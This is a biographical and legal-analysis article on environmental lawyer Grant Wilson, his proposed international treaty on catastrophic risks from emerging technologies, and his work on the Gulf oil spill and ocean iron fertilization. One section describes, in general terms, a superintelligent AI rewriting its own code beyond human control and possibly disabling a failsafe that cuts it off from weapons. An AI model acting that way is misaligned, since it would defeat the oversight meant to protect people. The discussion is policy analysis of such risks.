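# Grant Wilson: environmental lawyer, early deputy director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and head of the Earth Law Center

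## Who is Grant Wilson, and how did he come to work on global catastrophic risk?

Grant Wilson is an American environmental lawyer and the executive director of the Earth Law Center, a nonprofit organisation that drafts and defends laws giving rights to nature. Under the rights of nature doctrine, ecosystems or species have legal rights that people can enforce on their behalf. The Earth Law Center lists him as co-lead editor of a 2021 textbook on the subject and as a member of the World Commission on Environmental Law. In a profile for Lewis & Clark Law School, where he trained, he describes his work as giving a voice to nature and other "voiceless" entities.

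In 2012 and 2013, Wilson worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank, where he became deputy director within a year of finishing law school. His work there covered catastrophes that could kill millions of people or end the human species, and the international law that might prevent them.

### Law school and Cancún

Wilson earned a degree in environmental policy at Huxley College of the Environment, part of Western Washington University, according to *Grant Wilson*, an undated Planet Politics profile. He then earned a J.D. (the standard American law degree) and a certificate in environmental and natural resources law at Lewis & Clark Law School in Portland, Oregon. Advocate Magazine's alumni page *Grant Wilson ’12* places him in the class of 2012. Practising law also requires admission to the bar, which each state handles separately. Earth Law Center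 writes "Esq." after his name and Advocate Magazine calls him a directing attorney, but neither names the state or year of his admission.

Essentially the only source on Wilson's motives is a 2012 interview with Seth Baum, GCRI's executive director, for *Meet The Team Tuesdays*, a series of staff interviews on GCRI's blog. Baum introduced one of his later questions as "sales pitch time", so the conversation was friendly and had donors in mind, but Wilson's account is specific. He said he had gone to law school because international law seemed the best place to tackle the largest environmental problems, such as climate change and mass extinction. In 2010, while still a student, he represented several small island states (he did not say which) at the United Nations climate conference in Cancún. Seeing governments stall on emissions while the sea rose "was like watching these small islands drown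 in slow motion", he told Baum, and it made him want to work on large-scale catastrophes.

Wilson also came to the field through an interest in technology. He had long followed technology news, and "the deep ecologist in me", as he put it, worried that synthetic biology, the design of organisms from newly written DNA, could irreversibly harm the natural world. Deep ecology is the view that nature has worth apart from its use to people. He watched as the biologist Craig Venter made what was possibly the first synthetic organism and as nanomaterials, whose particles are far too small to see, spread through ordinary products. As his studies turned towards international law, he began to think that countries should perhaps work together to regulate the dangers of such technologies. Then he started reading about global catastrophic risk and found that it included many of the environmental problems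 he already knew.

### The email to Baum

Wilson found GCRI by searching Google for "global catastrophic risks", and in June 2012 he emailed Baum to ask for career advice. The email intrigued Baum because he thought legal thinking mattered to the field and few lawyers went into it. Wilson also had a paper to show, on international law and the emerging technologies of bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Baum thought it "pretty good" and compared it to the better parts of *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, a book by the American judge Richard Posner. In the paper's footnotes, Wilson recorded consulting online sources from January to April 2012, so he was working on it before he had any tie to the institute.

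GCRI was then about a year old. In *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*, Baum traced the idea to a conversation he had with Barrett, a risk and policy analyst, at the 2010 annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis. They launched the institute in 2011. GCRI describes its task as connecting scholarship with practice in government and industry, on events that could significantly harm or even destroy human civilisation. The think tank was small. Even in 2018, it had about one and a half full-time workers and a budget of around $140,000.

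The field was also small. In *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), notes by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, Baum named six organisations that worked on catastrophic risks in general, including GCRI. In such a small field, a new graduate with a finished paper could quickly become important. Within a few months Wilson was a Professional Associate, his paper was GCRI's first publication, and Baum was calling him central to much of the institute's work.

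### What counts as a global catastrophe

In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, Wilson defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could do "serious damage to human well-being" on a global scale. He took both the phrase and a threshold from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. An event that killed 10 million people would qualify and one that killed 10,000 would not, but cases in between are undefined, and Wilson granted that "serious" was somewhat ambiguous. An event need only affect several parts of the world to count as global.

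He sorted these risks by cause. The Spanish flu was a natural catastrophe, and a meteor strike would be another. The two world wars were man-made. He put climate change in an intermediate class because it results from the interaction between people and their environment.

An existential risk is a global catastrophic risk that could make humans extinct or severely and permanently harm the quality of human life. The harm must be permanent, so Wilson counted the world wars as global catastrophes but not existential ones, since humanity recovered from them. He counted nuclear war, climate change and all three of the emerging technologies he examined as both global catastrophic and existential risks.

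Baum told GiveWell that some writers use "existential risk" only for extinction, while Bostrom's definition includes anything that would greatly diminish what humanity and its descendants accomplish. He added that many people used "global catastrophic risk" in roughly Bostrom's sense. Wilson used "existential risk" in the broader sense, but his paper defined it inconsistently. In the body he defined it by what happens to humans, while in the abstract he wrote of "severe, permanent damage to the Earth", with human extinction as one possible form. The loss of most wild species would count under the abstract's definition but not the body's if the planet stayed comfortable for people. The abstract's wording is perhaps unsurprising, since Wilson called himself a deep ecologist.

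Wilson cited the astronomer Martin Rees for a fifty per cent chance of human extinction before the twenty-second century. Baum was more sceptical of that figure when he spoke to GiveWell, saying that it was sensitive to many poorly understood details and that he knew of no credible estimate of the total probability even for the next decade or two. Wilson's argument doesn't depend on the number. He thought any one disaster was fairly unlikely, but argued that society should take great care anyway because nobody can undo an existential catastrophe.

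### Treaties and standing

Two old rules make it harder to use the law to prevent such an event, and both matter for what Wilson later proposed.

The first rule is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. A government usually joins by ratifying, a formal act of consent that comes after signature. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but never ratified it, and so was never bound to make the emissions cuts in it. In *Emerging Technologies*, a popular article, Wilson (2012) explained that scientists can therefore take dangerous research to a country that has not joined. His example was the physicist Richard Seed, who said that if the United States banned human cloning, he would do it in Mexico or Japan. The problem is worse with an engineered virus, because the virus can spread back to the countries that joined the treaty.

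Joining a treaty does not guarantee that a state will act, either. The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries, including China and India, from mandatory emissions cuts, and Wilson told Baum that states often fail to do at home what a treaty requires of them. In both the interview and the article, he wrongly listed the Biological Weapons Convention among the treaties that the United States had not ratified. It ratified the convention in 1975. The other examples he gave Baum, such as the Law of the Sea Convention and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, are correct and are enough to support his point.

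The second rule is standing, the right to bring a case. In an American federal court, a person who sues must usually show that they have been injured or face a credible threat of injury. Wilson's example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that the European research organisation CERN switched on in September 2008. Walter Wagner, whom Wilson describes as a nuclear physicist, and Luis Sancho, the founder of a group opposed to the collider, sued the US Department of Energy to stop it. Critics feared that it might produce a black hole, or a "strangelet" that would turn all the Earth's matter into a super-dense lump. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed the case. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner had shown at most "potential adverse consequences", which fell short of a "credible threat of harm".

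Wilson objected that a court applying this test considers how likely the harm is but not how large it would be. A calculation of expected deaths partly supports him. He cited an estimate by Rees of about a one in 50 million chance of a global catastrophe from the collider. If the catastrophe would kill all seven billion people, that is 140 expected deaths, and a court would probably take seriously a factory that threatened 140 deaths.

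But if the size of a possible disaster could make up for thin evidence, judges would have to hear everyone who claimed that something might end the world. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint because it found the theories about black holes and strange matter unsubstantiated, and that reason applies however large the alleged disaster is. Wilson answered that judges without scientific training had dismissed these cases before anyone could test the evidence properly. He concluded that neither national nor international courts are equipped to deal with dangers that are unlikely but would have enormous consequences, so he settled on a new treaty instead.

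### Sixteen months at GCRI

Wilson spent a good deal of his time at GCRI trying to find money and recruits. Baum credited him with leading several fundraising efforts. In the interview, Wilson told possible donors that their money might do the most good at GCRI, because a global catastrophe would kill at least tens of millions of people and no other organisation was doing the same work. He told law students that much of the law already touched these risks, including American rules on handling deadly viruses, treaties on biological weapons, and banking laws meant to prevent a financial collapse. He asked any lawyer who was even vaguely interested to contact him.

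Wilson and Baum opened a campaign on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo, titled *Preventing Technological Disaster Through International Treaties*, to fund a full academic article extending Wilson's paper. Baum reported in *New IEET Article On International Treaties For Emerging Technologies* that they had hoped to raise $8,000 but raised $300, so they wrote a short article instead. *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) reviewed the international bodies that might take on such a treaty. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published it on 21 February 2013. Two months earlier, the same institute had published Wilson's article on regulation with Baum listed as an author. Baum explained on GCRI's blog that Wilson had written the piece and that his own name was there only because he already had status with the publisher.

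Baum announced Wilson's promotion to Deputy Director in an undated notice for GCRI, citing Wilson's legal background and nonprofit experience. In the list of blog posts below GCRI's *GCR News Summary March 2013* (2013), the notice comes between the one about the February article and the March newsletter, which dates the promotion to late February or March 2013. As deputy director, Wilson joined Baum and Barrett in building the organisation. Because the institute was so small, his work was varied. He collected news items from readers and posted newsletters and reports of online lectures, the last of which was GCRI's *October 2013 Newsletter* (2013).

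He also kept writing on law. He wrote a paper about the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the subject of GCRI's *Deepwater Horizon and the Law of the Sea*, and another with Baum on the ethics of bioengineering that people could use to cause harm. On 18 September 2013, while still Deputy Director, he gave an online lecture on geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale intervention in the Earth's systems to counter climate change.

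The record of Wilson's career is thin after October 2013. In the newsletter for November and December, Baum (2013) announced that GCRI was shifting its focus to four research topics and pausing its online lectures, but did not mention Wilson. It is unclear when or why Wilson left GCRI, what he did next, or exactly when he joined the Earth Law Center. According to Planet Politics, he led environmental campaigns in Kenya, Hungary and elsewhere before joining the Earth Law Center, but it gives no dates for them.

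Wilson was apparently at the Earth Law Center by the end of 2014. On 15 December the Center wrote to California's State Water Resources Control Board about the state's draft plan for safe drinking water, and the board filed the letter under his name. Earth Law Center's *Comment Letter* (2014) introduces the Center as an organisation that advances the legal rights of ecosystems and species, particularly the right of waterways to flow.

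## What treaty did he propose for dangerous technologies?

Wilson proposed a single binding treaty for all states, under which an international body of experts could restrict or ban dangerous research in every member country. It would first cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, then add other technologies as they emerged. He set it out in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, which the Virginia Environmental Law Journal accepted and GCRI posted in a prepublication version. He argued that these technologies could cause a global catastrophe, that existing law did little to prevent one, and that a treaty based on precaution could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

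### The urgent risk and the later ones

In 2012 Wilson thought that bioengineering already posed a risk of global catastrophe, and that nanotechnology and AI would pose one later. His main evidence was research from 2011, when Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and another at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread easily between ferrets. The natural virus had killed about 60 per cent of people with reported infections (the true rate is lower, since many cases go unreported), but only 346 people in all, because it rarely passes from person to person. Neither laboratory worked at the highest level of biological containment, BSL-4, although American and European guidelines recommended it. Wilson also listed earlier escapes from laboratories, including smallpox in 1978 and SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and China. The work was also getting cheaper,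 and an untrained person could order DNA strands long enough for some viruses and have them within six weeks.

Nanotechnology worried him less for the moment. He thought the nanomaterials already on sale might be toxic on a global scale, but he doubted that they could cause extinction. Future nanotechnology weapons might cause it, and so might tiny machines that copied themselves without limit, though he noted that some experts thought this extremely unlikely.

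He wrote that AI was "nowhere near" a dangerous level, citing as the state of the art IBM's Watson, which had beaten champions at the quiz show Jeopardy, and a Google car that had driven itself for 140,000 miles. But he took seriously the idea that a machine smarter than its makers could repeatedly rewrite its own code until nobody could predict or control it. Some researchers hoped to build moral values into such machines from the start, but Wilson answered that some people and companies would ignore those principles. A machine might also malfunction while running nuclear weapons or transport, pursue well-meant goals that conflicted with human interests, or compete with people for scarce resources. And if countries raced to build AI, the one most willing to give up safety for speed might win.

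Wilson took most of this from other writers, particularly the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk, and he did not try to rank the dangers by likelihood. Readers of GCRI's blog pointed out that he had misdescribed the Singularity Institute and had listed sarin, a chemical weapon, among biological attacks. A more important error was his claim that Martin Rees gave even odds of human extinction, which he based on a magazine review of Rees's book *Our Final Century*. In the book, Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, and civilisation could collapse without humans dying out.

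### Scientists judging their own work

Wilson had come to oppose relying on the courts because lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, including *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, had failed. The cases also led him to ask who had assessed the risk. CERN's own scientists had written almost all of the safety reports, and they found no danger. Wilson argued that money, career pressure and rivalry between laboratories could bias such judgments.

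He contrasted the reports with two outside estimates of the chance of disaster. Rees's estimate of one in 50 million implies 140 expected deaths. He attributed the other estimate, between one in a million and one in 10,000, to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and the top of that range implies 700,000 expected deaths. That spread is a good reason to want an independent assessment, but it would also have given a court very little basis for weighing the size of the harm.

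Wilson was not entirely fair to CERN. Nine days after the collider started, a faulty electrical connection melted and a ton of helium burst into the tunnel. Wilson cited this as a reason to doubt CERN's assurances, but a bad connection has no bearing on whether colliding particles can produce a dangerous black hole. He also left out CERN's main physical argument, that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. His demand for independent assessors is still sound despite these flaws, because a conflict of interest is a problem even when the scientists turn out to be right.

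### The gaps in existing treaties

Nanotechnology and AI were essentially unregulated at the international level, so Wilson concentrated on bioengineering, where there were at least some treaties to examine.

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on conserving living things, came fairly close to covering the problem. Article 8(g) requires members to "regulate, manage or control" the risks from using and releasing living modified organisms. Wilson argued that engineering a deadly virus counts as "use" even if the virus never leaves the laboratory. But the article gives governments no specific instructions on laboratory safety, training or monitoring, and the convention has no means of enforcement. Wilson reported that some members sought a moratorium on releasing and selling synthetic organisms in 2012, but the final agreement only urged countries to take a "precautionary approach".

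The Cartagena Protocol adds biosafety rules to that convention, but it is mainly about trade. Wilson read its Article 4 as covering only activities that cross borders, which would leave out most work inside a single laboratory. Article 17 requires a government to notify other countries if an escaped organism threatens them, but by then it may be too late. The protocol also requires risk assessments, but each government decides which risks it will accept. Countries can reasonably differ over modified crops, but one country's lax rules on lethal viruses can endanger all the others, however strict their own rules are.

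Wilson somewhat overstated this gap. His quotation of Article 4 uses wording from Article 2, which requires members to reduce the risks of developing and handling modified organisms and does not mention borders. The protocol therefore applies to domestic laboratories more than he acknowledged, though its terms are as general as the convention's.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological agents, but exempts those with a peaceful purpose. Research on a dangerous flu strain usually has such a purpose, such as preparing a vaccine, even though it could also help a terrorist. Lawyers and scientists call such work dual-use. The convention also has no system for checking compliance. Members negotiated over inspections for seven years before the Bush administration withdrew from the talks in 2001.

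The gaps that Wilson described were still there years later. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey first published in 2019, found that the Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no verification, while the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had around 500 staff. The survey also found no international law that directly governed the development of highly capable AI.

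Another weakness was that the United States, which has some of the most advanced bioengineering in the world, belongs to neither the Convention on Biological Diversity nor the Cartagena Protocol.

### How the treaty would work

Wilson thought states could amend the old treaties only by transforming them completely. He preferred one treaty for all three technologies because he expected them to merge. For example, a weapon might use a nanoparticle to carry an engineered organism and release it only if it detects certain genes in a person's DNA.

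The treaty would rest on the precautionary principle, the rule that governments may or must act against a serious hazard before science is certain about it. Many treaties contain a weak version. Under the United Nations climate convention, uncertainty should not be a reason for postponing action, but members are not obliged to act. World Trade Organization rules let a country restrict imports on health grounds while the evidence is incomplete, so the level of protection varies from country to country. Wilson wanted a stronger version, closer to the one in the treaty on trade in endangered species (CITES), whose members "shall" act in the best interest of a species when they are uncertain.

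Wilson took his threshold for requiring regulation from the European Commission. If the body of experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology exceeded the acceptable level of risk, every member state would have to regulate or even prohibit it. Its developers would then have to rebut the concern before they could continue. Wilson's example was a swarm of tiny robots designed to search for oil underground. This requirement reverses the burden of proof in the collider case, where Walter Wagner had to show a credible threat. Under the treaty, CERN might have had to show that there was no unacceptable threat.

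Wilson left the experts to decide what level of risk is acceptable and how much evidence makes a concern reasonable, so most of the treaty's content would depend on them. He modelled their powers on those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. They could require permits, set technical limits, ban technologies and punish violations that had not yet harmed anyone. The body would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society from around the world.

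A majority of member states, or perhaps two thirds, could override the experts. The experts could also draft changes to the treaty, including its extension to a new technology, and a vote of the same size would make these binding on every member state. Wilson's model was the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote. His proposal went further than the Protocol, under which adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. Wilson would have let a majority impose rules for an entirely new technology on a state that had voted against them. In his popular article, he was more accommodating and wrote that countries "would want to have veto power".

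Wilson also suggested that states set up "science courts", or that they create an international court open to ordinary citizens. The judges would be lawyers who understood science. American federal judges often ask whether scientific evidence is testable and whether other scientists accept it, and a prediction of global catastrophe will usually fail both tests. Wilson's national courts would have to consider minority scientific opinions, even untestable ones. This rule would have given Wagner a hearing, but it would also remove one of the main ways judges separate a serious minority view from a baseless one, and Wilson offered no replacement.

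Civil society would have seats on the body of experts, and the public could take part in public meetings and comment on major decisions before they were made, unless they were urgent. Scientists would have duties much like those of American lawyers, who must join a professional body and report serious misconduct by their colleagues. Dangerous laboratories would have to register internationally, announce certain experiments in advance and open their records to inspectors. Wilson also wanted states to cap the number of such laboratories so that regulators could keep up with them.

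The last measure he proposed was oversight of scientific publication. An American advisory board had recommended that journals leave out parts of the H5N1 research, but it could not compel them to. Wilson wanted an international body that could require scientists to remove sensitive details while still publishing the rest. H5N1 turned out to be an awkward example because, as he noted in the popular article, the journals had published the studies by December 2012 with the board's support. A binding order might have kept the details secret, but it might also have suppressed work that the board later agreed should be published.

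### A failsafe for superintelligent AI

"Reasonable grounds for concern" requires some evidence about how likely a disaster is. Wilson adapted another procedure from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for cases where no amount of research would give a probability. The experts would identify the worst plausible outcome and the steps that would prevent it. States would have to take those steps if they cost a modest amount and did not take money from other crucial needs.

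Wilson's example was a failsafe for any superintelligent AI with direct or indirect control over weapons. Nobody can calculate the chance that such a system would turn its weapons on people, so the experts would ignore the probability and consider the outcome, which could be mass death, and what might prevent it. A mechanism that cuts the system off from the weapons would probably be cheap compared with the weapons, so it passes the cost test. Each state would write the requirement into its own law, and the experts would approve the designs. The same reasoning wouldn't justify a ban on all AI research, because giving up the benefits of AI would be very expensive.

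The rule is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to agree on the odds, but the failsafe might not work. Wilson himself warned that an advanced AI might change its own programming, which could let it disable the mechanism. The European Union's AI Act requires a way of safely deactivating certain systems, and Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, called the practical effectiveness of such measures debatable. Inspection would also be hard, because foreign experts would need to examine some of a military's most secret software.

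### Getting a treaty, and getting states to obey it

In their February 2013 article, Wilson and Baum reviewed the organisations that might produce such a treaty. The UN General Assembly is the most common source of global treaties, but only a member country or certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda. The Economic and Social Council gives more than 3,500 non-governmental organisations some consultative status, but only a country can propose treaty text. The World Health Organization had concluded just one treaty, on tobacco, and AI lay outside its mandate. UNESCO was a good place for discussion but usually preferred non-binding rules. The OECD had only 34 members, all developed countries. The UN Environment Programme had a strong record on treaties, but engineered viruses and AI seemed to fall outside its remit.

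They thought the best option might be a new international body that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later. They acknowledged that poorer countries lacked the resources to administer more treaties and that some rich ones disliked international law. They thought it would take relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe to create the political will.

In his 2012 interview with Wilson, Baum's main criticism of the paper was that states have a great incentive to ignore such a treaty and develop the technologies anyway. Wilson admitted this was "very difficult". He said universal agreement would be a great start and would probably require massive public pressure. After that, he said, much would depend on the drafting, because specific duties work better than vague ones and states are more likely to comply if the treaty strongly deters violations and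 settles disputes effectively. He gave the WTO's dispute system as a good example and the Kyoto Protocol as a weak one.

This answers only part of Baum's objection. Clear duties make violations easier to identify, but the WTO system deals with tariffs and subsidies, which are hard to hide, and a country that wins its case can retaliate with trade restrictions. A secret laboratory or weapons programme is much harder to find, and retaliation is useless after an existential catastrophe. Wilson's treaty would punish violations before they caused harm, but only if someone discovered them, so it depends heavily on inspections. The WTO system has also proved less reliable than it seemed in 2012. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

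### Lerner's case against global governance

Baum doubted that states would obey the treaty. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Craig Lerner (2018), a law professor at George Mason University, questioned whether this kind of arrangement is desirable. He does not mention Wilson, but he attacks the treaty's underlying assumption that global threats need global institutions.

His argument is partly about feasibility. He says countries that expect to gain from AI or nanotechnology will not give up control of them, and individuals or small groups can do the experiments cheaply and out of sight. The second point fits Wilson's own account of mail-order DNA well. It fits AI less well now than it did in 2018, because training the most advanced systems takes enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide.

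Lerner also argued that a single institution tends towards groupthink, while separate groups try different things. He calculated that if ten independent teams each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. This is a good argument for having many countries look for vaccines or track asteroids, where one success is enough. But the same calculation applies to accidents. If ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of releasing a lethal virus, the chance of at least one release, which is all it takes to cause harm, is also about 65 per cent. Lerner's calculation therefore supports Wilson on preventing accidents, though not on finding remedies.

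The most damaging objection to Wilson's proposal is about accountability. Lerner feared that officials who believed they were saving humanity would override dissenters, and that voters would be unable to remove them. He thought the risk of a tyrannical global institution should count as a possible global catastrophe. Wilson's experts could ban a technology in every member country, and a country whose voters disagreed would have to persuade most other governments to reverse the decision. Public meetings and comment periods are a weak substitute for an election. Lerner preferred voluntary guidelines, like those biologists adopted at the Asilomar conference in 1975. But he conceded that scientists could easily evade or ignore such rules, which is why Wilson wanted binding ones.

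### Later legal work and the rules in 2026

Other lawyers have since made similar arguments. Druzin and colleagues also start from the precautionary principle and the threat of extinction. Wilson wanted a new treaty to create a duty to regulate, but they argue that states already have one, because precaution is a general principle of international law and human rights law protects the right to life. If they are right, governments are already obliged to act on AI, although somebody would still have to work out the specific rules. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, also draw on earlier international law and consider effective cooperation on emerging technologies feasible. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected many overlapping institutions to govern AI, with no single regulator, which is close to the piecemeal approach that Wilson had considered and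 rejected.

By late 2026, international rules on AI were still far from what Wilson had proposed. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Druzin and colleagues criticise it for not specifically addressing existential risk. It also excludes national defence, so it would not cover Wilson's proposed failsafe for AI-controlled weapons. The United Nations has had a scientific panel on AI since 2025, but it assesses evidence and has no power to regulate. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Some of these aims resemble the reporting and inspection duties Wilson proposed, but the compact is only a proposal,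 and the G20 falls far short of the worldwide membership he thought necessary.

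## How did he apply existing law to particular hazards?

Wilson thought that bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI needed a new treaty. In his other legal articles from these years, he worked mostly with existing treaties and tried to show what they required of governments in particular cases.

### The dispersant in the Gulf of Mexico

Between 20 April and 15 July 2010, after an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, about 4.9 million barrels of crude oil escaped from a BP well into the Gulf of Mexico. BP responded with more than 1.7 million gallons of Corexit, a chemical dispersant that breaks an oil slick into droplets, which drift down into the water. Planes and boats spread about a million gallons on the surface. BP piped the rest into the leaking wellhead, some 5,000 feet down, which nobody had done before.

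Dispersants spare beaches and marshes, but they expose fish larvae and other life below the surface to more oil. Wilson thought it was impossible to say whether the benefit had outweighed the harm in the Gulf. In *Deepwater Horizon and the Law of the Sea*, which the Boston College Environmental Affairs Law Review published on 30 January 2014, he argued that American rules did not ensure that it would. To get a dispersant onto the Environmental Protection Agency's list, a manufacturer had to show that it dispersed 45 per cent of the oil in a flask and report how toxic it was, but the rules set no upper limit on toxicity. Regional officials had then approved every listed product for the Gulf in advance. A month into the spill, the agency told BP to find a less toxic dispersant than Corexit within 24 hours. BP replied that it had no better option and kept using Corexit.

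Wilson measured these rules against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 194 requires states to take all necessary measures against marine pollution, using the "best practicable means at their disposal". Corexit is toxic, so it fits the convention's definition of pollution. But read literally, the article would forbid even a small dose of poison that neutralised millions of gallons of sludge, so Wilson interpreted it in light of Article 192, the general duty to protect and preserve the marine environment. He concluded that a state may allow a dispersant only if it does more good than harm overall and no alternative would do better, but American law did not guarantee that either condition would be met.

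The agency's own tests complicate his case. Such tests measure the concentration that kills half the animals, so a lower figure means a more toxic substance. Tests for the official list, done on a small fish, gave 10.7 for ordinary fuel oil and 2.6 for the same oil mixed with Corexit 9500, which makes the mixture about four times as toxic. When the agency tested the crude that was leaking, it got 3.5 for the oil and 7.6 for the mixture, so Corexit roughly halved the toxicity. Wilson suggested that this was merely a "lucky outcome", because officials had only the worse figures when they approved Corexit. He is right if Article 194 imposes a duty to take care, as most lawyers understand it. But the result weakens any claim that Corexit made the spill worse, at least for the two species the agency tested.

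His demand for the best dispersant is harder to defend. He dismissed "practicable" as a concession to developing countries, and in several places he misquoted "best practicable means" as "best possible means". BP said it had only one alternative in sufficient quantity, and using what is in stock is arguably practicable in an emergency. Wilson argued more convincingly that the government could have made drilling companies stock a better product in the years before the spill.

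He also relied on Article 195, which forbids states from moving damage from one area to another or transforming one type of pollution into another. Dispersants move oil from the surface into the deep and turn a slick into a plume, so he concluded that the United States had probably breached this duty too. But the same reasoning would also count against burning the oil, which Wilson suggested as one alternative to dispersants, because burning turns water pollution into air pollution. He could have avoided this problem by allowing an exception for measures with a net benefit, as he had under Article 194, but he mentioned that possibility without adopting it.

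### What follows if the United States never joined

The United States is not a party to the convention, so nobody can enforce it against the country as a treaty. Wilson argued that these articles still bind the country as customary international law, the rules that states consistently follow because they believe they must. He cited a 1983 directive as evidence of practice, writing that President Reagan had told federal agencies to follow all of the convention except the part on deep seabed mining. For evidence of belief, he cited the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 and Agenda 21 of 1992, two non-binding documents that the United States had supported. Antrim and Johnson also write in *Law of Sea Implications for Gulf Spill* that the country agreed to abide by the treaty without joining it.

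Reagan's published statement was narrower than Wilson made it sound. It accepted the convention's balance of interests on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation and overflight. Customary law therefore supports a general duty to protect the sea much better than a detailed rule about choosing dispersants. American courts will also apply a federal statute over a conflicting customary rule. Wilson mostly wrote that the United States "should" comply, and his argument works better as a case for reform than as grounds for a lawsuit.

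The Environmental Protection Agency later adopted some of the reforms Wilson wanted. Its 2021 rules require monitoring when responders use dispersants underwater or for long periods, and in 2023 it set toxicity limits for listed products. There is no sign that Wilson's article influenced either change.

The last part of the article is about microbes that scientists might engineer to eat spilled oil. Wilson found no substantial evidence for rumours that BP had secretly released some in the Gulf. He thought such microbes might pose a global catastrophic risk in the long term, but not in the short term. Article 196 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to prevent the introduction of new species that may cause significant and harmful changes to the sea. Under the American law on toxic substances, however, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a microbe posed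 an unreasonable risk, and could weigh that risk against economic benefits. The Department of Agriculture could act only if the microbe threatened plants. Wilson wanted the developer to prove safety instead and to address the worst case, including a global catastrophe, much as in his proposed treaty. In 2016 Congress addressed one of his criticisms by telling the Environmental Protection Agency to stop considering costs when deciding whether a substance's risk is unreasonable.

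### A hundred tons of iron

Iron feeds plankton, which take up carbon dioxide as they grow. Some of that carbon may stay in the deep ocean, though nobody knows how much. In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation put about 100 tons of iron sulphate into the Pacific, some 200 nautical miles west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in British Columbia. The project's stated purpose was to restore salmon stocks, but it was also a geoengineering experiment. Its leader, Russ George, had earlier led Planktos, a company whose plans first brought ocean fertilization to international attention in 2007, according to Columbia Law School's *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion and Marine Geoengineering*.

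Wilson's lecture on the case, "Murky Waters", became an article in the Texas International Law Journal in 2014. He concentrated on the two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996. GCRI's *Grant Wilson Gives Lecture on International Law for Geoengineering* summarises his argument, which relied on the treaties' distinction between "disposal" and "placement". They restrict the disposal of matter at sea but exempt its placement for another purpose, provided that this is not contrary to their aims. The corporation wanted its iron in the water and was not trying to get rid of it, so it had a fair claim to the exemption.

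The claim is doubtful because of the condition about aims. The treaties exist to protect the sea from pollution, and in 2008 their members resolved that the treaties cover ocean fertilization and that only legitimate scientific research should be allowed. Wilson concluded that the project might barely satisfy the letter of the treaties but appeared contrary to their aims. Canada was therefore probably obliged to have laws restricting it.

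The Convention on Biological Diversity was no clearer. Its members worded their 2008 decision as a request to governments, with an exception for small studies in coastal waters, though Currie (2012) describes it as a moratorium in *A Brief Primer on Ocean Fertilization in the CBD*.

Other lawyers thought the legal position was simpler. Legal Planet's *Canada's Ocean Fertilization Flap and Its Significance* (2012) rejected the claim that the project violated international law and described such interventions as existing in "a near legal vacuum". Wilson's "probably" still seems about right. The resolutions were not binding by themselves, but the condition about aims is in the treaties, which bind their members, and a resolution by all the members is good evidence of what they take those aims to be. Soon afterwards, the members also expressed "grave concern" about the project (Marine Link, 2012).

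He was more cautious about whether Canada had broken its obligations. A request under Canada's access to information law had shown that the government knew of the project and might have been able to stop it, and the corporation claimed that the government had helped. Wilson thought there were too few public facts to settle the matter, though he called Canada's monitoring and enforcement clearly suboptimal. In the discussion after the lecture, someone pointed out that abstaining from geoengineering also carries risks, so the precautionary principle might not favour a ban. This is a difficulty for Wilson, because if both acting and not acting could be catastrophic, the principle does not settle which to choose. One would have to compare the two worst cases, and nobody at the lecture knew what the worst case for ocean fertilization was.

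### Ocean geoengineering law since the lecture

In October 2013, a month after Wilson spoke, the members of the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would remove the ambiguity he had described. It would regulate placing matter in the sea for marine geoengineering, whether or not the matter is being disposed of. Ocean fertilization would be illegal except for legitimate research under a permit. The amendment defines fertilization by the intention to stimulate growth in the ocean, so a plan to feed salmon would be no defence. It cannot take effect until two thirds of the protocol's members accept it, and by 2025 only a handful had.

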